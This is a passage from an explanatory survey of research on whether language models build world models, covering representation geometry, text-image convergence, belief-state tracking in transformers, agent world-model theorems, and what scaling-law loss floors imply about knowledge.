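In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from circles and lines to other kinds of symmetry. Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, written as sequences of symbols. The co-occurrence of chords should stay roughly the same under transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and under inversion, which mirrors the chords and so swaps major and minor. Symmetry under both reduces the co-occurrence matrix from 300 independent numbers to 19, which still account for 82% of its variation.

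The theory then predicts that the chords lie on two interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths (C, G, D, A and so on). The predicted positions matched those computed from the chorales with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the chord names lowered the similarity to 0.40. A small transformer trained on chord sequences showed the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.91.

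The astronomical example is less conclusive. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models prompted about closeness in the sky arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts a sphere plus finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the spherical counterpart of sine waves. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the predicted order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the basic sphere matched the real sky with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the names were shuffled.

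Storan and colleagues then looked for the same sphere in text. They found no trace of it in general Wikipedia text. Of 24 astronomy books, four passed a test of whether objects close together in the sky also appear close together in the text, and all four were guides for observing the sky. Embeddings from these four matched the real sky with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. But the researchers had chosen the books for almost the same property, which accounts for part of the match. About one book in 24 would also pass such a test by luck. According to their simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as sharp as Mistral's. A model's training data could well contain that much, but it could also contain star catalogues that list the coordinates, and the experiment can't show which source the model relied on.

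### Do models of text and models of images converge?

All the structure so far comes from the way people write. A model trained only on images provides a separate comparison, because photographs don't depend on writers' habits. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, they converge on a common representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. They argue that, for an idealised learner, the similarity between two representations approaches the pointwise mutual information of the events behind them, the same quantity as in the word embeddings. Those events are the same whether someone photographs them or writes about them. The argument assumes that each event has exactly one picture and one description.

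Two networks have no coordinates in common, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. Take n images with captions. For image i, let Aᵢ be the k other images that the image model places closest to it. Let Bᵢ be the k other captions that the language model places closest to caption i. The score is the share of items on both lists:

sᵢ = |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

averaged over all i. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and k = 10. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, applied this measure to DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters. They got 0.135. On average the two models agreed on 1.35 of the ten neighbours, where chance would give about 0.1.

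When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs instead, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, two models can agree simply because there are no closer candidates. For example, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions of pictures, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. These neighbours don't match, although both are reasonable.

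Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself did not cause the fall. A score of 0.008 still means that something is shared, since chance would give less than one in a million, though many of the closest matches that remained were near-duplicates. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection by always taking the nearest 1%, agreement between text and images stayed stable. So language models and image models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently.

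Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words and correlated the distances between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. The correlation rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words, where it was little more than half the correlation between two image models.

Huh and colleagues had also predicted that better language models would agree more with image models. In the original setup, Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow this trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced much of this discrepancy to the captions. Across 21 language models, they correlated scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with agreement with an image model. The correlation was 0.46 for short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66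 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on mathematical word problems showed no significant correlation with agreement, which makes sense if language and image models share knowledge about things but not skill at reasoning.

This result restores support for the trend but not for the strong form of the hypothesis. Herbst and colleagues also compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they measured agreement on broad categories. Text and image models scored a little above 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

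### Whether more scale would close the gap

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that some of the gap will remain at any scale, because pictures and sentences contain different information. The captions "A small bird sits on a branch in a tree" and "A very cute small bird perched on a branch" are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.97, but the photographs they describe have a similarity of −0.06. A caption that calls a picture "green" also leaves out the shade, which no later processing can restore.

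Text conveys some relations that pictures barely show, even if it may lack the exact look of a bird. Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. In text models, the right answer was among the ten closest concepts more than 75% of the time. In image models, this happened less than 45% of the time, probably because it is hard to photograph a country or an abstract idea.

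Gideoni and colleagues measured only existing models, so the claim about models of any scale depends on the argument about missing information. That argument is convincing against complete convergence, but it gives no estimate of how close the two kinds of model could come. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial convergence is likely.

There is also evidence that next-token prediction doesn't capture all of the available agreement. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, instead trained a text encoder to give two texts about the same image the same representation, with a second loss term to keep it from giving every text the same one. On the original test with 1,024 pairs, their 109-million-parameter encoder scored 0.184. The best language model they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154, though it is about 660 times larger.

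Their explanation is that the training objective determines what a network can ignore. Two people describing the same scene use different words, so the encoder learns to drop the wording. But the beginning and continuation of a document share an author and a style, so a network that predicts the next token has to keep track of both. Its representation therefore contains a lot that no image model could match.

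The comparison with Qwen makes the new method look better than it is. An image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each image, so information from the images entered the training data. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with paraphrases made without access to the images, a smaller encoder's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Another run of the large encoder, with a different weight on one term of the loss, scored only 0.121.

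In a better-controlled comparison, which used the same network and texts for both objectives, next-token prediction scored 0.111 and the new objective scored 0.184. The new objective still had one advantage, because it used information about which texts belonged to the same image. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun gave next-token prediction the same information by joining two captions of the same image into one training text. Its score rose only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the new objective scored 0.062 on the same captions.

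## When next-token prediction requires tracking a hidden state

Even if text contains plenty of information about the world, training pushes a model to use it only when doing so improves next-token prediction. One way to find out when it does is to work out what a model would have to represent to get the next-token probabilities exactly right. For simple artificial processes, researchers can calculate this and then check whether trained networks represent it.

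### Enough for the next token, enough for the whole future

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to predicting what comes next. But "what comes next" can mean two things. A summary S is sufficient for the next token if

P(xₜ₊₁ | S) = P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

and sufficient for the whole future if

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | S) = P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ)

A summary of the text so far that is sufficient to predict the whole future is also sufficient to predict the next token, but the reverse is false. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a language that has only two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a summary that omits the first letter still predicts the second perfectly. But the third letter repeats the first, so the same summary can't predict it better than chance.

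Hu and colleagues wrote out a perfect next-token predictor for this language. Just before its output, it has the same two numbers, (−1, 1), after A and after B. It has (1, −1) after AC and (1, 1) after BC, so it also predicts the third letter correctly. A transformer can do this because self-attention gives it access to the earlier tokens at every step. A recurrent network carries only a fixed set of numbers forward, so it can't recover the first letter after dropping it. A perfect recurrent predictor must therefore carry enough information to predict all later tokens, while the last layer of a perfect transformer only needs enough to predict the next one.

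Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose adding a second task to ordinary next-token training, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next last-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the last-layer activations are sufficient for predicting the whole future sequence. The hand-written predictor for ACA and BCB would fail the second task. Its activations after A and B are the same, and the next token is C in both cases, so no network could use them to predict the two different activations that follow.

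### A walker on a grid

The ACA example shows what is possible but not what training produces. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks trained on a process simple enough for exact formulas. A walker starts at the origin of a grid, moves one square left, right, up or down at each step, and must be back at the origin after 20 steps. All routes that meet these conditions are equally likely. The tokens are the moves, and the data don't include the walker's position.

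Suppose the walker is at (2, 0) after 6 steps. It could have taken any of 225 routes to get there, but the route makes no difference to what can follow. The probability of each possible next move is

P(move) = ¼ · (1 + μ·Δu) · (1 + ν·Δv)

The formula uses diagonal coordinates, u = x + y and v = x − y, because every move changes both of them by one. A move to the right raises both and a move to the left lowers both. A move up raises u and lowers v, and a move down does the opposite. Δu and Δv are these changes, +1 or −1. μ and ν are the distances still to go, divided by the number of steps left:

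μ = (0 − u) / (20 − t), ν = (0 − v) / (20 − t)

At (2, 0), u and v are both 2, and 14 steps remain, so μ = ν = −2/14 = −1/7. The four probabilities are

- left: ¼ · 8/7 · 8/7 ≈ 0.327
- right: ¼ · 6/7 · 6/7 ≈ 0.184
- up: ¼ · 6/7 · 8/7 ≈ 0.245
- down: ¼ · 8/7 · 6/7 ≈ 0.245

Counting gives the same result. To bring u from 2 back to 0 in 14 steps, the walker needs eight steps that lower it and six that raise it. All orders are equally likely, so the next step lowers u with probability 8/14. It lowers v with the same probability, independently of u. Only a move to the left lowers both, so the probability of that move is (8/14)² ≈ 0.327.

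The probabilities for the next move therefore depend only on μ and ν. A walker at (1, 0) after 13 steps has the same μ and ν as one at (2, 0) after 6 steps, so its four possible moves have the same probabilities. But the first walker has 7 steps left and the second has 14, so predicting all the remaining moves requires both the position and the time.

The researchers trained 36 small transformers, with one or two layers each, on the first eight moves of such walks and of two variants. In one variant, the walk ends at either (−4, 0) or (4, 0). In the other, the walker must avoid obstacles on its way back to the origin. On all three tasks, the transformers reached the lowest possible loss.

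In the main experiments, a linear function of x/t, y/t and the logarithm of t accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in the activations just after the first attention step. The attention head gives roughly equal weight to every move so far. Each move contributes a vector, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors, so the average encodes the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. A second contribution depends only on the place in the sequence and supplies the time. Near the output, the activations instead followed the logarithms of the next-move probabilities, because the feed-forward network had turned position and time into a prediction.

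The first stage was nearly the same in all three variants. Well-trained networks from different variants scored 0.95 to 0.97 after attention on a similarity measure that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same states in the same way. The feed-forward network then adapted the activations to each variant. For instance, the similarity between a network for the original walk and a one-layer network for the obstacle walk fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

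In the obstacle variant, blocked squares at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0) mean that a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can only go up or down, with equal probability. The next-move probabilities are therefore the same for all three positions, but the probabilities of later moves differ. The activations after attention still separated the three positions, which predicting the next token alone does not require.

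But this is weak evidence that the loss caused the networks to represent position. Summing the moves gives the position directly, so a representation of it would not count as a learned world model under the definition Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. The researchers themselves attribute the extra detail to the architecture, since attention can work out the average displacement in one step with little computation, whether or not the task needs all that detail.

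Their comparison with recurrent networks supports this. They trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted about as well as the transformers, except for the smallest ones on the obstacle walk. Linear probes could read position and time from their activations too. However, position and time accounted for only 48 to 79% of the variation in the activations and were mixed with other information, and no separate stage exposed the position before the network computed the prediction. So two networks can predict equally well and both track the walker, even if only one contains something that looks like a map. The researchers did not test either kind of network on walks unlike those in training.

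### Belief states

A walker's moves determine its position, but a text usually leaves the situation behind it uncertain, so a predictor can at best work out how probable each possibility is. A *hidden Markov model* is a simple example: a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can track the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities, called the *belief state*, contains all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones.

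Write the belief state as a row of probabilities η. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

This is Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities using evidence. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats forever. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random bit", and an observer who joins at an unknown point gives each a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first token is 0. It was either the fixed 0, with probability ⅓, or a random bit that came out as 0, with probability ⅓ · ½ = ⅙. Dividing each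 by their sum, ½, gives a probability of ⅔ that the fixed 1 is next and ⅓ that the fixed 0 is next.

If the first two tokens are 01, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. If they are 10, the observer gives "about to emit 0" and "about to emit 1" a probability of ½ each. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 after 01, while after 10 it depends on what the next token is. A network that treated the two histories alike would predict the next token just as well but make mistakes on the following one, unless it went back to the earlier tokens. This is why Shai and colleagues expected transformers to keep information about the whole future somewhere in their activations, though the proof covers only recurrent networks.

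Shai and colleagues first experimented with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form an intricate fractal. They trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear function from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief states. The function's outputs reproduced the fractal, which became sharper over the course of training. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each set of activations was paired with the wrong one, the fitted points clustered at the centre of the triangle.

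Mess3 can't show whether a network represents more than it needs to predict the next token, because its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. The second experiment therefore used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the states themselves with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between their next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

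That is good evidence that the network represents information about the future beyond the next token. But the probe could recover these belief states only from the activations of all layers together, not from any single layer. Perfect prediction also doesn't require a linear representation, since another researcher had built a transformer by hand that solves the same task without one. Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network updated its belief states.

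### From artificial processes to language models

Natural language would need an enormous number of hidden states. Ten hidden variables with three possible values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and a probability for every combination wouldn't fit into the few thousand activations that a language model has at each layer. If the variables are independent, though, separate belief states for all ten take only 20 numbers in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers do represent independent variables separately, each in its own set of directions nearly perpendicular to the others. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports the same for two hidden processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered both belief states almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992.

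Natural-looking text is harder to study. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The current direction was the hidden variable. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of switching to one of the two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. Knowing the switching rules and Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, Jerpelea could calculate the correct belief state at every token.

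The new model tracked the active direction only partly. A probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess. A control model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other direction, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words. The remaining 0.08 came from having learned which directions follow each other. This gain disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

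Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open, already trained language models with up to nine billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of processes, this fit was clearly better than the correct next-token probabilities could explain.

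Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations at the last ten letters to encode a different belief state, and the model's predictions moved towards those implied by that state. Inserting a random belief state did not produce the same change. This is evidence that the model uses the belief state, but every belief state determines a set of next-token probabilities, so the edit may have worked through those alone. We don't yet know whether the state's extra information about later tokens affects the model's later predictions.

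For most of the families, probe scores were also surprisingly high on activations from sequences with no memory beyond the previous letter. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the model the paper examines most closely, were typically only as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees the last three to five letters. A model's activations can therefore contain information about the belief state that is not fully reflected in its predictions.

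### Log probabilities of hidden concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theorem about text in general. They assume that a set of hidden concepts, such as the topic or the mood, generates both the context x and the next token y. Let c be one combination of values for all the concepts, and let p(c|x) be its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the context. The theorem says that a model's last-layer activations f(x) are approximately

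f(x) ≈ A · log p(c|x) + b

where log p(c|x) is a list with one entry for every combination, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The logarithm comes from the way a language model computes its output. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token, the log probability of each token is a weighted sum of the last-layer activations. The theorem connects these log probabilities to the log probabilities of the concepts. If it holds, it explains why linear probes so often work and why adding a fixed vector to the activations can change a concept such as gender.

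The paper calls its conditions mild, but together they are demanding:

- The model's next-token probabilities are exactly right.
- Once the concepts are known, the context gives no further information about the next token. The "concepts" must then include everything relevant to the next word, down to how far the sentence has got.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
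- The output weights of different tokens are varied enough, which is nearly always true.
- A single token, taken alone, changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, and adding the next token to the context barely changes their log probabilities.

The last condition partly undermines the conclusion. The matrix A consists of differences in each combination's probability given different tokens. The smaller these differences are, the less the activations depend on the concepts.

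The abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* in the ICLR 2026 listing describes the linear transformation as "invertible", which would mean that one could recover the full posterior from the activations. The full text omits the word, and the claim can't be true in general. With 30 yes-or-no concepts, the posterior has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, but there are only a few thousand activations, so many different posteriors must lead to the same activations.

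The test on real models is indirect. Liu and colleagues took 27 sets of word pairs that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen", and trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. Each classifier aligned much more with the average difference in activations between the words in its own pairs than with the average differences for other concepts. The theorem predicts this, but so does almost any account in which models represent such concepts linearly, because each classifier was trained on the same pairs it was compared with.

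### World models from success at goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, derive a world model from a different premise, success at many goals that take several steps. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, which it can observe fully. P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then someone who only sees which actions the agent chooses for which goals can estimate every P with an error of at most

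√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 100 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.065. The model recovered from an agent's choices is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on what will happen when it tries action a in state s 100 times. The first bet wins if it ends up in s′ at most k times, and the second wins if it ends up there more than k times. The agent's first action shows which bet it has chosen. Suppose P is 0.3. A competent agent picks the second bet when k is small and the first when k is large, switching at about k = 30. Dividing the switching point by 100 gives the estimate of P. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover, but the recovered model still had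 a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

This is a stronger kind of world model than a belief state, because it covers how actions change the world. The theorem would apply to a language model that reliably achieved goals like these, however it came to do so. Low prediction loss is not one of the premises, and good next-token predictions don't establish that a model can achieve such goals. The goals in the proof are also unusual, such as making something happen at most 30 times in 100, and an agent could be bad at them but good at most useful tasks. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem proves only that the agent's choices contain the information about how actions change the world, not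 that the agent uses a model to plan.

They also prove that even perfect choices reveal nothing about P if the agent pursues only goals it must reach immediately after its first action. This theorem is about what someone can infer from an agent's actions, so it doesn't show that next-token predictors, which also train one step at a time, need no world model. A predictor outputs probabilities, which contain much more information than a choice between actions.

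### How close to perfect a predictor must be

Researchers could calculate the correct belief state for all the artificial processes and compare it with the activations, but nobody can do this for English. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They point out that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can describe any text, so English has a belief state in principle. But that belief state would be far too large for a model's activations to represent, and a theory of perfect prediction doesn't determine which parts an imperfect model leaves out. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can also produce exactly the same sequences, which is the same problem as with the mirror-image maps.

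An imperfect model might predict the grid walker's moves well without representing its position. At (2, 0) after 6 steps, a perfect predictor has an expected loss of 1.366. A model that ignored the previous moves and gave each direction a probability of ¼ would have a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.386, which is within 1.5% of perfect. Shortcuts in more complicated data can work much better than this one, and some networks that predict almost perfectly still fail tests of whether they have a coherent map.

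## How much the training loss rewards knowledge of the world

The transformers learned to track the grid walker even though this lowered their loss only slightly. Knowing a single fact about the world lowers the loss on ordinary text by far less, so whether the argument's second condition holds depends on how little a fact can lower the loss and still be learned in training.

### What one fact is worth

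Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people can continue most texts in more than one way. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the average loss into this unavoidable part and the model's own error. Let P(x) be how often a context x occurs, pₓ the true probabilities of the next token after it, and qₓ the model's probabilities. Then

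L = Σₓ P(x) · H(pₓ) + Σₓ P(x) · KL(pₓ ‖ qₓ)

The first sum is the entropy of text, which training cannot reduce. The second is the excess loss, to which each context adds its error multiplied by its frequency. The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they are equal.

Suppose a fact matters at one token in 100,000, and knowing it raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.9. This lowers the loss at that token by log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 0.0000085 bits, far too small to notice on a graph of the loss. But a training run of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 million tokens where the fact matters.

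Rarity doesn't make the individual corrections smaller. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) gives the gradient on the model's output scores at each token as the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 gets a correction of 0.5 on that token's score, however unusual the context. A batch of four million tokens would contain about 40 such corrections, though the rest of the batch also changes the same weights to improve other predictions.

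The tiny average reduction in loss is therefore not a major obstacle to learning a common fact. A fact that matters at only one token in a trillion is harder to learn, because it comes up only ten times in a run of ten trillion tokens. General patterns have an advantage because they reduce the loss in many different cases. For example, a model can use texts about cups, phones and apples to learn that things fall when people drop them.

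### "The last bits are deepest"

Gao's 2020 argument depends on the order in which a model makes these reductions in loss. Grammar and spelling affect next-word prediction loss much more than meaning and logic do, so the model learns meaning and logic last. In Gao's rough illustration, a program that picks each word from the few before it gets halfway from random text to the entropy of text. Grammar covers half of the remaining distance, staying on topic covers half of what is then left, and logical consistency covers half again. This leaves about 6% of the original distance for everything subtler. Gao did not measure these fractions.

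Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes a similar progression in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings the loss down to about 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7.

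The later improvements in loss are very small. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to its loss, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Gwern estimates that describing someone in a story as alive and ten sentences later as dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because the gap between a model and a person consists of whatever the model still fails to understand.

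*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives some support for this order, reporting that models learn the long-range structure of text only gradually. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had interpreted his own experiments as suggesting that context beyond about 100 characters adds little.

Gwern also explains why the argument once seemed unconvincing. A model with a low enough loss might have to be intelligent, but reaching that loss could take more text than exists, or the model could keep learning surface detail indefinitely. GPT-3 largely removed these doubts for Gwern. The blogger nostalgebraist remained more sceptical, pointing out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the loss could stop falling before it reaches the entropy of text, once the only patterns left are too hard for the models to learn.

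### How close models are to the floor

Researchers can't observe the entropy of text directly, so they usually estimate it from a *scaling law*, a curve that relates loss to the size of the model and its training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022 to more than 400 models, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

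N is the number of parameters (mostly weights), D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve in 2024 and got 1.82. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) presents both fits. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the part of the loss above E is 13% of the total with the original constants and 8% with the refitted ones.

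The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models of computer code. Hoffmann's gave a substantial floor, while a newer one called Farseer gave a floor near zero. The paper defends the lower floor because a long enough passage occurs only once in a corpus and so has only one continuation there. But that makes the continuation predictable only to someone who has seen the corpus. A new text could still continue in several ways.

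In a more recent estimate, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on web text from August 2026, chosen to reduce overlap with the training data. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334 nats per byte, or 0.48 bits. They estimated the floor at 0.317 nats, which makes the excess about 5% of the loss. Their method also allowed floors from 0.260 nats up to the best model's loss of 0.334, so the excess could be anywhere from 0 to 22% of the loss. They call the uncertain floor their most important limitation.

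A loss of 0.48 bits is already well below the 0.7 that Gwern gave for people, though the comparison isn't fair because the texts were different. Still, it suggests a problem with using average loss to measure understanding. A model can predict names, set phrases and web-page boilerplate better than a person does, and so have a lower average loss even if it reasons worse.

An excess of 5% could also reflect more missing knowledge than it seems to. At four bytes per token, it is about 0.1 bits per token, which is as much as a model would save by knowing 11,000 facts like the one in the example. If the facts are 1,000 times rarer, the equivalent is 11 million facts.

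### What the remaining loss consists of

Most of the remaining loss probably has little to do with knowledge of the world. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues recorded the loss of several models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits dominated the average. The model had given these tokens a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,000. Many of them are presumably unfamiliar names or free choices of wording that no amount of knowledge would make predictable.

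*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) presents a way to sort such tokens. If a larger model is confident where a smaller one is not, the smaller model lacked knowledge it could have had. If both are unsure, the next token may be random, or both models may lack the same knowledge.

Some of the loss comes from facts the model hasn't learned. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes small models that look facts up instead of storing them all in their weights. These models predicted Simple English Wikipedia articles better than standard models of the same size. But encyclopedias are unusually full of facts, so the gain on ordinary text may well be smaller.

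Other results count against Gao's claim that only meaning and logic remain once a model has learned grammar. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a larger vocabulary lowered the loss on the 2,500 most common words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The average loss still fell because common words dominate it. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that extending training to a trillion tokens, mostly of general web text, clearly improved answers to trivia questions but only slightly improved those to mathematical word problems. The researchers attribute the smaller improvement to a shortage of good mathematical text.

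On the other hand, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Models with the same loss did equally well on twelve tasks, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had seen. So loss can be a good guide to ability among models trained in similar ways, even though a lower loss doesn't guarantee improvement in any particular ability.

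### Whether memorisation can buy the same gain

Gwern expects memorisation to work well early in training and then fall behind general methods. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so with enough examples, a general method of addition takes less space to store than a table of answers.

This works for arithmetic but not for every kind of knowledge. A person's date of birth doesn't follow from a general rule, so a model has to memorise it. The position of an object in a new story can't be stored in advance, so the model has to work it out. Between these extremes, partial rules often work. A model that associates "Janelle" with "she" gets the pronoun right without tracking who is in the scene.

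A partial rule weakens the pressure to learn a better representation, because the better representation reduces the loss only by the difference between the two. Suppose a partial rule has already raised the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.85. A proper representation that raises it to 0.9 then reduces the loss by only another 0.08 bits, about a tenth of the reduction in the original example. This calculation doesn't show whether more training eventually replaces the partial rule, but studies of models at different points in training can help to answer that.

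The loss can even favour fitting accidents of the training data. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* isolates the reduction in loss that a model achieves just by reproducing how often each continuation occurred in training. Its experiments used artificial sentences that required the model to combine two facts. In every run, a network trained on all the tokens ended up less accurate on out-of-distribution questions than one trained only on the answers.

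### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues offer a theory of how many small savings add up to a smooth scaling law. They suppose that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, starting with the ones they need most often. The share of predictions that need the k-th piece follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

If every piece lowers the loss by the same amount on each prediction that needs it, the excess loss after the model has learned n pieces is proportional to the sum of the remaining pₖ, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The loss then falls smoothly even though the model learns each piece all at once. If a piece takes τ examples to learn, a model trained on D examples learns the pieces up to the n for which D · pₙ = τ. The excess loss is then proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

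Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed such a power law. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. Performance on each puzzle improved suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The exponent α determines how quickly the returns from additional pieces diminish. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for Pythia, which would mean that halving the excess takes about 4,000 times as many pieces. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.34, which would mean only about eight times as many. Much of this difference probably arises because the Pythia fit has no term for the entropy of text, which sets the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that omitting this term makes exponents look far too small. It also reports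 that Hoffmann's two-variable formula fits poorly and has no theoretical basis.

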